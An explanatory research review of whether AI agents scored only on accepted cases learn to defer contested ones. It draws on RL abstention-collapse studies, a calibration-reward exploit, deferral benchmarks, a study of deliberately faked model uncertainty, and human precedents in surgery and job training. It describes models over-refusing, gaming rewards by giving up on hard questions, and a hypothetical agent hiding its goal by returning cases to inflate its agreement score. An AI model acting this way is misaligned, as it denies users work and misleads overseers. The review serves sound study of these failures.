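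It might be expected to recover once it defers so much that it is missing the easy gains. To see why this can fail, let a be the probability that the agent answers a given question. Training adjusts a number v that determines a through the formula a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The force that training exerts on v is

a(1 − a) · [ p − λ(1 − p) − β(v − v₀) ].

The first part of the bracket is the expected gain from answering. The last part is a standard penalty for drifting away from the original model, where v₀ is the original value of v and β is the strength of the penalty. Designers rely on this penalty to prevent a collapse, but the factor a(1 − a) multiplies both parts. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. So when the model rarely answers, both the incentive to resume answering easy questions and the pull back towards the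 original model become very weak.

Meanwhile the average reward rises from −0.50 towards 0, so anyone watching only the reward would see steady improvement. Che and colleagues prove that this collapse would not happen if each question had its own v, because the losses on hard questions could not affect the easy ones.

The researchers tested the explanation on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short trivia questions. The training set mixed questions that the model usually got right with enough hard ones to make answering everything a losing policy. On 500 held-out questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer each of these questions 256 times, it was still right 94–97% of the time. For at least 432 of the 500 questions, its accuracy was, by a cautious statistical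 estimate, above the level at which answering earns more reward than declining. With 256 attempts per question, this is much stronger evidence than eight attempts per problem could give that the model was declining questions it should have answered.

A control run shows that the pressure to hand back questions came from the reward signal on the hard ones. When the researchers removed that signal and changed nothing else, the model still answered the easy questions with a median probability of 1.000.

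A single run with a 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, but it began answering again after more than 6,000 steps, and the median returned to 1.0. A collapse can therefore be temporary, although many training runs would stop long before recovering. The theory's proofs cover only simplified models. In the experiments, the model chose between answering and refusing with its first word, so the results don't cover refusals in free text.

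Bottman and Oblomkov explain why some runs recover early in training. The model answers less often while answering earns less reward than abstaining, but each answer also gives it practice. The model answers more often again if this practice raises its accuracy above the break-even threshold before it stops answering. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, that threshold was 75%. The model's accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, and after 100 steps it was still answering 94% of new problems. At four times the critical penalty, the threshold was about 90%, and accuracy reached only 77–80% before the model stopped answering.

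The researchers tested the effect of practice more directly on logic puzzles, where the safe choice was an unproved claim instead of "I don't know". In one version, a checker rewarded only valid answers. In the other, a lottery gave rewards at random, with the same average reward at the start, so improving did not raise the reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below the break-even point, all nine lottery runs settled on the safe choice, while five of the nine checked runs did not. The researchers did not run this comparison for abstention itself.

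### When the learned threshold differs from the intended one

Many of these experiments use a training method called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The standard version also divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Che and colleagues show that this can cancel the designer's choice of penalty for wrong answers, λ, when answers are rare. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets a normalised score of −√7, or about −2.65, whether λ is 3 or 9. A lone correct answer gets +2.65. Training then behaves as if λ were 1, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to one half. If a designer chose λ = 9 so that an agent would decide only when 90% sure, training could still push it to answer, occasionally, when it is 60% sure. This is the opposite error from collapse,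 but it means that the stated penalty is a poor guide to what the agent has learned.

Some designers choose λ = 1 from the start. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold at one half however hard the questions are. They propose a reward of 1 − 2p̂ for abstaining, where p̂ is the share of the model's attempts at the question that were right. The reward for abstaining is then −0.8 if the model succeeds in nine attempts out of ten, and 0.8 if it succeeds in one out of ten.

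This change doesn't move the break-even point. The average reward for an attempt is 2p̂ − 1, which is less than the 1 − 2p̂ for abstaining only when p̂ is below one half. But the change doubles the difference in reward between abstaining and attempting, so the model gets a stronger signal on both easy and hard questions. When Pan and colleagues put the new reward directly into GRPO, it weakened the signal for correct answers to hard questions, and accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the fixed reward. They then applied it as a separate correction after normalisation, which handled abstention better than the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 test sets. Each result comes from a single training run.

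Zhang, Fan and colleagues also tie the reward to difficulty, but they estimate difficulty from an earlier version of the model that had trained without the option to decline questions. They cut the reward further whenever the model declines more questions than this estimate predicts. In their best setting, the model trained from scratch declined 24.6% of questions instead of nearly all. For the version that had first learned to search, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy over all questions fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

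Both methods depend on knowing how well the model does when it answers. If the model declines a question in every attempt, the correction in *TIAR* has no answers to use, so it cannot by itself reverse a complete collapse. Either method would discourage the refund agent from returning routine requests, but would still reward it well for returning contested requests on which it usually disagrees with the manager.

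### Giving up hard questions to protect a confidence score

An agent can learn to abandon hard cases even if nobody offers it a reward for abstaining. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied models that give an answer together with a confidence c between 0 and 1. One of their reward schemes pays 1 − 2(1 − c)² for a right answer and −2c² for a wrong one. Honest confidence is the best policy for any given answer. But a model that is right with probability p and honestly reports c = p earns on average

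p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative when p is below one half. By giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with a confidence close to 0, it earns about 0. On a question it would get right 30% of the time, an honest attempt earns −0.12, so giving up pays better.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with this scheme. Its accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems fell to almost zero, compared with 39–53% (depending on difficulty) when they rewarded correctness alone. On questions about short texts from which the researchers had removed some of the sources, the relative loss was larger for hard questions. Compared with training for correctness alone, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions (a relative loss of about 15%) and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones (about 54%). In some responses the model wrote "Unknown" and gave a confidence of 0. The same scheme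 barely changed accuracy on another mathematics set, and the researchers leave open when the exploit appears.

Giving correctness more weight relative to the confidence score fixes this. Suppose the reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the agent's stated confidence. An agent that attempts the case and honestly reports its probability of being right, p, then has an expected reward of p², which is never worse than giving up. Models trained this way mostly kept the accuracy they reached when rewarded for correctness alone.

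Che and colleagues use a similar combination to keep a model from learning to abstain on almost every question. Their model must answer every question during training and report its confidence, and the designer applies a threshold to that confidence only after training. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80% as accuracy improved, whereas a model trained with an option to abstain had stopped answering almost entirely. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they haven't shown that confidence stated in words would work as well.

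### From correct answers to a principal's choices

All of these studies reward models for answering questions correctly, not for agreeing with a principal's contested choices, and no person takes over the questions that the model declines. The models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The experiments show that rewards can produce excessive abstention, but they don't test whether rewards also produce excessive deferral in agents that act for somebody.

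The arithmetic applies to the refund shop more readily than the results do. At λ = 9, Agent B, which matches the manager on 85.6% of all requests, would lose by deciding everything, while Agent A, at 94.6%, would gain. If B's training collapsed in the way Che and colleagues describe, B would return even the routine requests, and the manager would soon notice. Partial abstention is harder to notice. In the run at 1.25 times the critical penalty, Bottman and Oblomkov's model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the rest, which looks like sensible caution. In the refund shop, a stronger version of this pattern would remove many of the contested requests from the agent's record.

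An agent may also learn something different from practice there. A model that keeps attempting hard mathematics problems can get better at them, while an agent that keeps deciding contested refunds, and loses reward when the manager disagrees, can at least learn to predict her choices and might come to share her priorities. If it learns early to hand these requests back, it stops being corrected and may finish training with the goal it started with. This is an inference from the race, and these experiments don't test it.

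A habit of abstaining is not evidence of intent either. Che and colleagues' collapsed model declines questions that it answers correctly more than 90% of the time when forced to answer. Its training record fully explains this behaviour. Losses on the hard questions lowered the model's general tendency to answer, and once it had almost stopped answering, the reward for starting again was too weak to reverse the change. Someone who didn't know this history could easily mistake the behaviour for deliberate concealment of ability.

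## Have AI systems been shown to misuse the option to hand back cases?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI agent hands back contested cases to protect an agreement score. Researchers have measured how readily language-model agents ask for help, in tests and in everyday use. One group has shown that a company can make a model express false uncertainty about people the company would rather not serve. None of these studies found an agent gaming its score, and on longer tasks the agents' usual fault was asking for help too rarely.

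### Escalation when no score depends on it

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested deferral on records of real human decisions. They asked eight language models to predict whether hotel guests would keep their bookings, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether crowd-workers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher. Each model first had to make a prediction, usually with a hint about how predictable such cases were. It then saw its prediction and chose either to act on it or to escalate. The experiment therefore recorded a prediction even for the cases that the model escalated.

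How often a model escalates depends on its estimate of its own accuracy and on the level of doubt at which it escalates. If a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%, but it overestimates that chance by 10 points, it will escalate only when the real chance is below 65%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated the two influences by comparing escalation rates with and without hints about accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of loan cases without a hint, and also 30% when the hint implied 85% accuracy, they took 85% as the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

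The models estimated their own accuracy at 76% to 97% on average, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Confidence did not predict willingness to act. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy but was among the models most inclined to escalate. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments. A lender who saw a model hand back applications with predictable outcomes might suspect a motive when the model had only underestimated its accuracy.

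Six of the models were also tested on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a survey in which people choose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The models escalated between 68% and 100% of these. Escalating this often was reasonable because, without hints, none of them predicted the person's choice more than about 71% of the time. At a cost ratio of four to one, the threshold is 75%, so a model this inaccurate should escalate everything unless it can tell its good predictions from its bad ones. An agent that kept loan decisions and returned moral dilemmas would have the same kind of record as the revenue-minded Agent B, but these models had no agreement score to protect.

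Escalation rates did not track accuracy across models, though. Without hints, Qwen3.5-9B was right on 52% of the dilemmas, barely better than chance, and escalated 71%, the lowest share of any model. Mistral Small 24B was right on 68% and escalated all of them.

An earlier study found nearly the opposite behaviour. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. In 14 comparisons from a study of human participants, people chose the less popular patient in 17% of responses, while the models did so in between 0.2% and 6%. The models diverged from people in the scenarios where people disagreed with one another. They also rarely chose to express indecision, for example by flipping a coin, when given that option. An agent that behaved this way would decide contested cases itself and agree with people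 less often on them. The two studies' results don't contradict each other, because they used different models and flipping a coin is different from handing the choice to a person. But they suggest that how often an agent defers on moral questions depends heavily on what it can do instead of deciding.

How often a model hands back cases may also depend on whether it is acting or only giving an opinion. *DelegationBench* (2026) uses 156 synthetic scenarios to measure when agents should check with their users. Every model tested stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging a proposed action. A model that escalates every dilemma in a questionnaire may therefore escalate fewer when it has the tools to act.

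DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to correct the models' thresholds. They set the penalty for an error at four times the penalty for asking and counted how often two models made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

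Stating the costs helped GPT-5-mini immediately but barely helped Qwen3.5-9B until it could also reason at length. Reasoning without the stated costs improved Qwen's predictions but made it escalate less, so it acted on its own too often.

Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. With an error rate of 30% and a cost ratio of four, the result is 1.2, so the model should escalate. After training, the model made the right choice almost every time, even for film ratings, which were not in its training data. Without the hint, however, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48–68% of the time at a cost ratio of four. It had learned to apply the rule when given its accuracy, but the refund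 agent would have to estimate its own.

### Agents that guess instead of asking

Agents don't usually defer too much on longer tasks. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted several gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks that leading models can usually solve. A gap, or "blocker", is a missing, ambiguous or contradictory piece of information that the agent needs and can't realistically guess. For example, one database task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Agents usually find the gaps only after starting work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

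The agent can ask about a gap through a tool called ask_human. A second language model plays the human and has a list of the planted gaps. If the agent's question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The agent is asking for clarification rather than handing back the case, but because the researchers planted the gaps, they can count exactly how many questions were necessary.

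They combine two measures. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that targeted a gap. The combined score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so it penalises asking many useless questions. Suppose an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps, and four of the questions each uncover a different gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but the agent's Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

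The table shows the results for database tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
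| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

On programming tasks, the same models solved 67–85% with full information and 1–9% when they had to ask for missing information. The newest models in the published results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, solved 29% and 27% of all tasks when they had to ask. According to Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the public leaderboard for the test, the prompt tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and instructs them to ask about anything they can't resolve themselves, so the low scores aren't explained by agents not knowing they could ask.

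The drop in solved tasks overstates how often agents fail to ask, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If an agent had a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others, it would find all four in 13% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts 34% of the time. Still, the GPT models in the table missed more than three quarters of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

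These agents clearly weren't asking too many questions to protect a score, but the benchmark wouldn't have revealed it if they had been. Trinh and colleagues accept a gap only if it has a single unambiguous resolution, which excludes contested cases. If they had included a choice between goodwill and revenue, any question about it would have counted as necessary, whatever the agent's reason for asking.

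Trinh and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. Without the bonus, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a new gap. In a task with four gaps, the bonus adds 0.25 for each new one, which lowers that threshold to about 15%. Training on this reward improved both recall and precision on new tasks, and a model trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks. Small models rewarded for abstaining have sometimes learned to decline nearly everything. Here, useless questions reduced the reward, and useful ones gave the agent information it needed to finish its work.

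### More questions on harder tasks

Agents in everyday use ask for clarification more often when tasks get harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On more complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often and users interrupted it more often, but the agent's questions increased faster. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to the study's summary, it also asked more than twice as often as users interrupted it on the most complex tasks.

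Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures.

The increase would look much the same whether the agent was using good judgement or gaming a score. Complex tasks contain more steps on which the agent might do something the user doesn't want. Suppose the user is better off being asked whenever the chance of this is above 10%, and that this is true of 5% of steps in simple tasks and 15% in complex ones. An agent with good judgement would then ask three times as often on complex tasks. A gaming agent might ask whenever the chance was above 2%, which could be true of 20% of steps in simple tasks and 50% in complex ones, so it would ask 2.5 times as often on complex tasks. The gaming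 agent asks far more questions overall, but an observer couldn't tell that this was excessive without knowing how likely each step was to go wrong.

The reasons Claude Code stopped don't show whether it misused the option to hand back decisions either. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or seek approval for an action (11%). Claude itself sorted the sessions into these categories. Offering a choice may prevent a bad decision, or it may hand the user a decision that the agent could have made well. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that Claude Code sometimes carried on when it should have asked.

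The study does show that people give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. A selective record could mislead users when they decide how much freedom to give, as it misled the manager who went on holiday. Part of the increase may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they hadn't stopped supervising the agent.

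### False uncertainty on purpose

A model's owner can deliberately make it hand back chosen cases. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender makes its model report low confidence for these people, then sends them into a long review that many will abandon. Regulators see few refusals, and the low confidence looks like caution.

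The researchers showed that further training can lower a model's confidence on a chosen group while keeping its predictions for that group accurate. In one experiment, the model predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. The target group was applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. Accuracy barely changed, either overall (91.7% before and 91.8% after) or within the group (93.6% and 93.7%), so an auditor who checked only accuracy would not have detected the manipulation.

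This manipulation is meant to disadvantage people covertly, and its effect on the score is incidental. If the loan model handed back exactly the target group's cases, its accuracy on the rest would fall very slightly, because it is better than average on that group. In another experiment, the model predicted incomes, and the target group was married people in professional jobs. They made up about 8% of the data, and the model's accuracy was 76% for them, compared with 85% overall. Handing back their cases would raise its accuracy on the rest by 0.8 percentage points. Someone who wanted a better score would pick a group like this one, where the model is less accurate, and wouldn't need to fake much uncertainty to justify it.

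Confidential Guardian, the researchers' method for detecting the manipulation, relies on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. An auditor runs the model on reference cases with known answers, groups the predictions by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with the share that are correct. A model that reports 60% confidence but is right 90% of the time may have been manipulated to understate its confidence. In the loan experiment, the manipulation produced an 11-point gap between confidence and accuracy at the confidence level it targeted. In an image experiment that targeted pictures of willow trees, the gap was 58 points.

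A lender may refuse to show an auditor its model or may submit false confidence scores. The method therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The lender commits to a particular model and proves that this model's calibration error on the reference cases is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed. The proof took about 0.4 seconds per reference case for the loan model and up to about five and a half minutes per case for the larger image models, so a large audit of such models would take a lot of computing time.

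A failed audit does not prove manipulation, since models can be badly calibrated for innocent reasons. A pass can also be misleading if the reference data include too few cases from the target group. In the researchers' tests, detection became less reliable as they removed such cases. The audit also relies on averages, so opposite errors can cancel out. If a model states 60% confidence for two equally large groups but is right in 90% of cases in one and 30% in the other, its average accuracy is 60% and it passes, even though it is much too unsure about the first group.

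Agents like B are harder to judge when cases really are uncertain. Suppose B reports a 40% chance of matching the manager on each contested request, and matches her on 40% of them. B is perfectly calibrated, so it passes the audit even if it returns every contested request. It would also pass if it honestly reported 97% confidence on routine requests and returned those because someone had set its threshold at 98%. The audit can show that an agent's doubts are real, but not that they justify handing back the case.

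### The experiment nobody has run

A direct test would separate gaming from honest deferral by changing only the scoring. Researchers could collect refund requests that a manager had already decided and build two agents with known goals, one like A and one like B. As in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, each agent would record a decision on every request before choosing whether to return it. One condition would score agreement with the manager only on the kept cases, and the other would score it on every case, including those returned. The costs of asking and of errors would be the same in both. More deferral of contested requests in the first condition would be evidence of gaming.

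The test wouldn't need to be large to detect a substantial effect. With 200 contested requests in each condition, a rise in deferral from 50% to 65% would be about three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

The researchers should also include requests that are uncertain for reasons unrelated to the agent's goals, such as a blurred photo of a damaged parcel. They could use hints about the odds to make the chance of disagreement equal for both kinds of request. An agent that only wanted a higher score would then return both equally often. If B returned the contested requests more often, that would suggest it was concealing its goal, though B might instead think the manager should make those choices.

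Researchers could test whether a trained model plans around its score by telling it how the score works. The model might take the description as an instruction to score well, so they would also need runs that don't mention a score. To test for a learned habit, they would need to train several separate copies under each scoring rule, because training runs with the same reward can produce different results.

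If no agent changed its behaviour, the researchers would still need to know whether their test could detect gaming. They could try the test on an agent trained to return contested requests only when doing so raises its score. Rabanser and colleagues similarly built false uncertainty into a model before trying to detect it.

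## What happened when doctors and agencies were scored on cases they could refuse?

People have worked for decades under scores that cover only the cases they accept. Two American programmes provide detailed evidence of how people respond to such scores. In one, states published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients. In the other, the federal government judged job-training centres by how many of their trainees found work.

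### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York State began publishing the death rate of each hospital's coronary bypass patients, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing similar report cards in November 1992. Bypass surgery is elective for most patients, so a surgeon can turn someone down, and a patient who never has the operation does not count toward the published death rates.

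Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, examined the effects using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The records covered almost 1.8 million heart attack patients and nearly a million bypass patients between 1987 and 1994. They measured how ill patients already were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before admission, and compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

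Heart attack patients provided a check on the comparison, because hospitals have little choice about whom they admit in an emergency. If the report cards led surgeons to select patients, bypass patients in the two states should have become healthier relative to those elsewhere, but heart attack patients should not have.

| Change in prior-year hospital costs, 1990 to 1994 | Heart attack patients | Bypass patients |
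|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | +8.5% | −7.0% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | +8.6% | −1.6% |
| All states without these report cards | +9.4% | +0.1% |

After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the report cards led to bypass patients whose prior illness was about 4–5% less severe. They found no such change among heart attack patients. They also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, though other surveys found little effect on decisions.

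Much of the shift came from extra operations on healthier people. A heart attack patient's chance of a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from about 13%, entirely among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. For sicker patients, the chance barely changed in the main comparison, though it fell by about one point relative to the three neighbouring states. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open blocked arteries, even though the report cards covered only bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals had become more cautious about all invasive procedures for sicker patients.

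Among the sicker patients, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and the rate of repeat heart attacks rose by roughly half a point, on a base of 5.5%. Whether the study finds more deaths among them depends on when the report cards are assumed to have taken effect. Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Hospital spending per heart attack patient rose by about 3–4%, but the increase was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the two states only with their neighbours. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

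When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, as earlier studies had done, the report cards seemed to have saved lives. Deaths within a year of admission fell by about one percentage point. The researchers attribute this drop to a healthier mix of patients rather than better care. Agent B's 97% on the requests it kept misleads the manager in the same way.

The study is limited because only two states had report cards of this kind, and the data cover at most their first four years. Some of the sorting was also beneficial. Teaching hospitals in the two states took on a growing share of the most severely ill heart attack patients, and a good deferral policy likewise sends difficult cases to those best equipped for them.

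Later reviews are more favourable to public reporting but still describe selection. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) notes that deaths after heart surgery in New York fell substantially when the report cards appeared, but that it is unclear whether publishing them was the main cause. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, find evidence that some outcomes improved modestly and that surgeons avoided high-risk patients.

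### Why risk adjustment did not prevent selection

New York knew that surgeons who took the hardest cases would look worse, so it also published risk-adjusted death rates. Risk adjustment uses recorded facts about patients, such as age and other illnesses, to predict how many would die under average care, then compares that prediction with the number who died.

The weakness of risk adjustment is that a surgeon who examines a patient learns things the database doesn't record. Suppose the formula gives every patient with diabetes a 4% risk of dying, but surgeons can tell that half of them have a 2% risk and the other half 6%. If a surgeon operates on 100 patients from the low-risk half, the formula predicts four deaths and about two occur. An equally skilled colleague who operates on 100 from the high-risk half is also predicted to have four deaths but has about six, so the colleague's adjusted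 death rate is three times as high. Recording the severity of the diabetes would help, but surgeons could still choose patients based on anything the database left out.

Dranove and colleagues give two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even if they knew no more about them than the database records. One is that the number of deaths varies more by chance among sicker patients. Among 100 patients with a 2% risk of death, the number of deaths typically differs from the expected two by about 1.4. Among 100 with a 20% risk, it typically differs from the expected 20 by about four. A correct risk-adjustment formula accounts for the higher average but not the wider spread, and a surgeon may fear public disgrace after an unlucky year more than they value an equally lucky one.

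The other reason applies to weaker surgeons. If skill matters most for very sick patients, a weak surgeon who treats only healthy ones gets results close to a strong surgeon's. Agent B benefits in the same way when it keeps only routine refunds.

Better adjustment would also leave a problem with the average itself. Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, modelled a hospital that chooses whom to treat and knows how it will be scored. Suppose a mildly ill patient has a 99% chance of surviving with surgery and 98% without it, while a severely ill patient has an 80% chance with surgery and 50% without. The best choice for the hospital depends on the score:

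| What the score rewards | Whom the hospital treats | Total gain in survival chances |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival of treated patients | Mildly ill patient only | 1 point |
| Average gain from treatment | Severely ill patient only | 30 points |
| Total gain from treatment | Both | 31 points |

Wang and colleagues prove that rewarding the total gain leads the hospital to make the best choices for patients as a whole. However, the regulator needs an unbiased estimate of how patients would have fared without treatment, and it must know everything about them that the hospital uses to choose. If the hospital knows more, its choices can again depart from what is best for patients. In some of their experiments, the hospital's choices also got worse when the regulator used all the information it had.

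### Job-training centres that chose when to be measured

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded more than 620 local centres to train disadvantaged people for work. The centres had wide discretion over whom to enrol, what training to provide and when to close a trainee's case. The programme aimed to raise long-term earnings, but measuring that meant estimating what people would have earned without training. One experiment to do this, at just 16 centres, took seven years and cost an estimated $21 million.

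The Department of Labor therefore used quicker measures, which Courty and Marschke (2003) describe in *Making Government Accountable*. The most important was the share of trainees who had a job on the day their centre closed their case. Each centre had a target, which the department adjusted for local economic conditions and the characteristics of the centre's trainees. Centres that beat their targets could receive extra funding, sometimes equal to 20–30% of their regular budget.

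Under an earlier programme, centres had kept some people's cases open for two or three years after last seeing them. The department concluded that centres were putting off closing the cases of people without jobs, and it now required them to close a case once the person had received no training for 90 days. Centres then typically closed a case at once if the trainee finished with a job. If not, they waited until the person found one or the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been 20% lower on average if centres had reported them on the last day of training.

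Centres timed closures around their annual targets. At the end of the year, centres narrowly above their target tended to hold back unemployed trainees' cases until the next year. Centres far above or far below their target tended to close these cases straight away, because they could no longer affect that year's award. Waiting could have been good practice, since some people need a few weeks to find work, but trainees' needs didn't depend on how close the centre was to its target. The pattern is therefore strong evidence that the score was driving the decision. The centres that did this most also produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke think that managing the closing dates took resources away from training.

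In 1990 the department replaced these measures with ones based on employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. Nine of eleven administrators who answered a survey said staff then began to monitor people throughout those three months. Some centres provided childcare or transport, or urged employers to keep former trainees on. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, but the administrators said their centres stopped contacting people and finding them jobs once the three months ended.

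In 2000, a successor programme extended the period to six months and added a comparison of earnings before and after training. This reduced the incentive to choose people who would have earned well anyway, but earnings often dip just before someone enters training and would have recovered without it. A 2002 government report, quoted in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), still concluded that the need to meet targets "may be the driving factor" in deciding whom local centres served.

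Courty and Marschke see a cycle in which officials introduce a measure, local managers learn to game it, and officials revise it, though they acknowledge that politics may also have influenced some of the revisions. Their explanation implies that testing a measure before anyone is rewarded for it isn't enough. High employment rates might identify the best centres at first, then stop doing so once other centres learn to raise their rates by choosing when to close cases. Courty and Marschke suggest measuring employment on a random date within a long period, so that centres can't prepare for a particular day.

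### Did choosing easy clients do much harm?

Critics of the job-training programme worried most about cream skimming, the practice of enrolling people who were likely to find work anyway. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) found in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that cream skimming would have made little difference to the programme's overall benefit. They used an experiment at 16 centres that had randomly assigned accepted applicants to receive training or go without it for 18 months.

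The experiment could not show how much any one person gained, because nobody was in both groups. The researchers therefore assumed that training did not change people's order in the earnings ranking, and compared people at the same rank in each group. Among women, the gain was roughly the same from the 20th to the 90th percentile, so enrolling a woman near the top of that range instead of one near the bottom would have made little difference to the programme's total gain. Women in the bottom fifth gained nothing in the 18 months measured, because they had no earnings with or without training.

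The benefit from training also showed few clear differences by education, employment history or receipt of welfare. However, the samples were small and some estimates differed widely, so the researchers could not rule out larger effects for particular groups. Their conclusion is also about efficiency, so turning away people with the greatest need may still be unfair, even if others benefit just as much.

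It is also unclear how much cream skimming took place. A study in Tennessee estimated that 61.6% of participants would have found jobs if they had been chosen at random from those eligible, compared with the actual 70.7%. But some of the gap may reflect who chose to apply. At a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured applicants with lower expected earnings, which Heckman and colleagues interpret as a wish to help the neediest despite the incentives.

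The results for surgery and job training are compatible, because selecting easy cases does more harm when difficult cases would have benefited more from being accepted. Dranove and colleagues' results suggest that this was true of heart patients, whereas most women in the training experiment gained about the same amount. But a score can be misleading even when selection does little harm. Heckman and colleagues found that the job-training measures were almost unrelated to trainees' long-term gains, and sometimes negatively related.

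### Which lessons apply to a deferring agent?

Like the surgeons, the refund agent may be able to predict which cases are likely to go badly, and it can refuse them. Its score may cover only the cases it accepts. If it can also leave requests pending, it can influence when they count towards its score, as the training centres did.

A surgeon has private knowledge about the patient that the regulator lacks. The manager, by contrast, can read every request the agent reads, but she can't see how likely the agent is to disagree with her. A request is difficult for Agent B because Agent B's goal conflicts with the manager's, and the customer's file doesn't record that goal. Adjusting an agent's score for the difficulty of its cases can therefore miss the factor the agent uses to choose cases, just as risk adjustment did.

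The consequences of refusal also differ. Patients whom surgeons turn away may get worse treatment, but when the agent hands back a refund request, the manager decides it. The refund shop therefore has no direct counterpart to the harm to sicker patients, though the agent's record can be misleading in the same way as the surgeons'.

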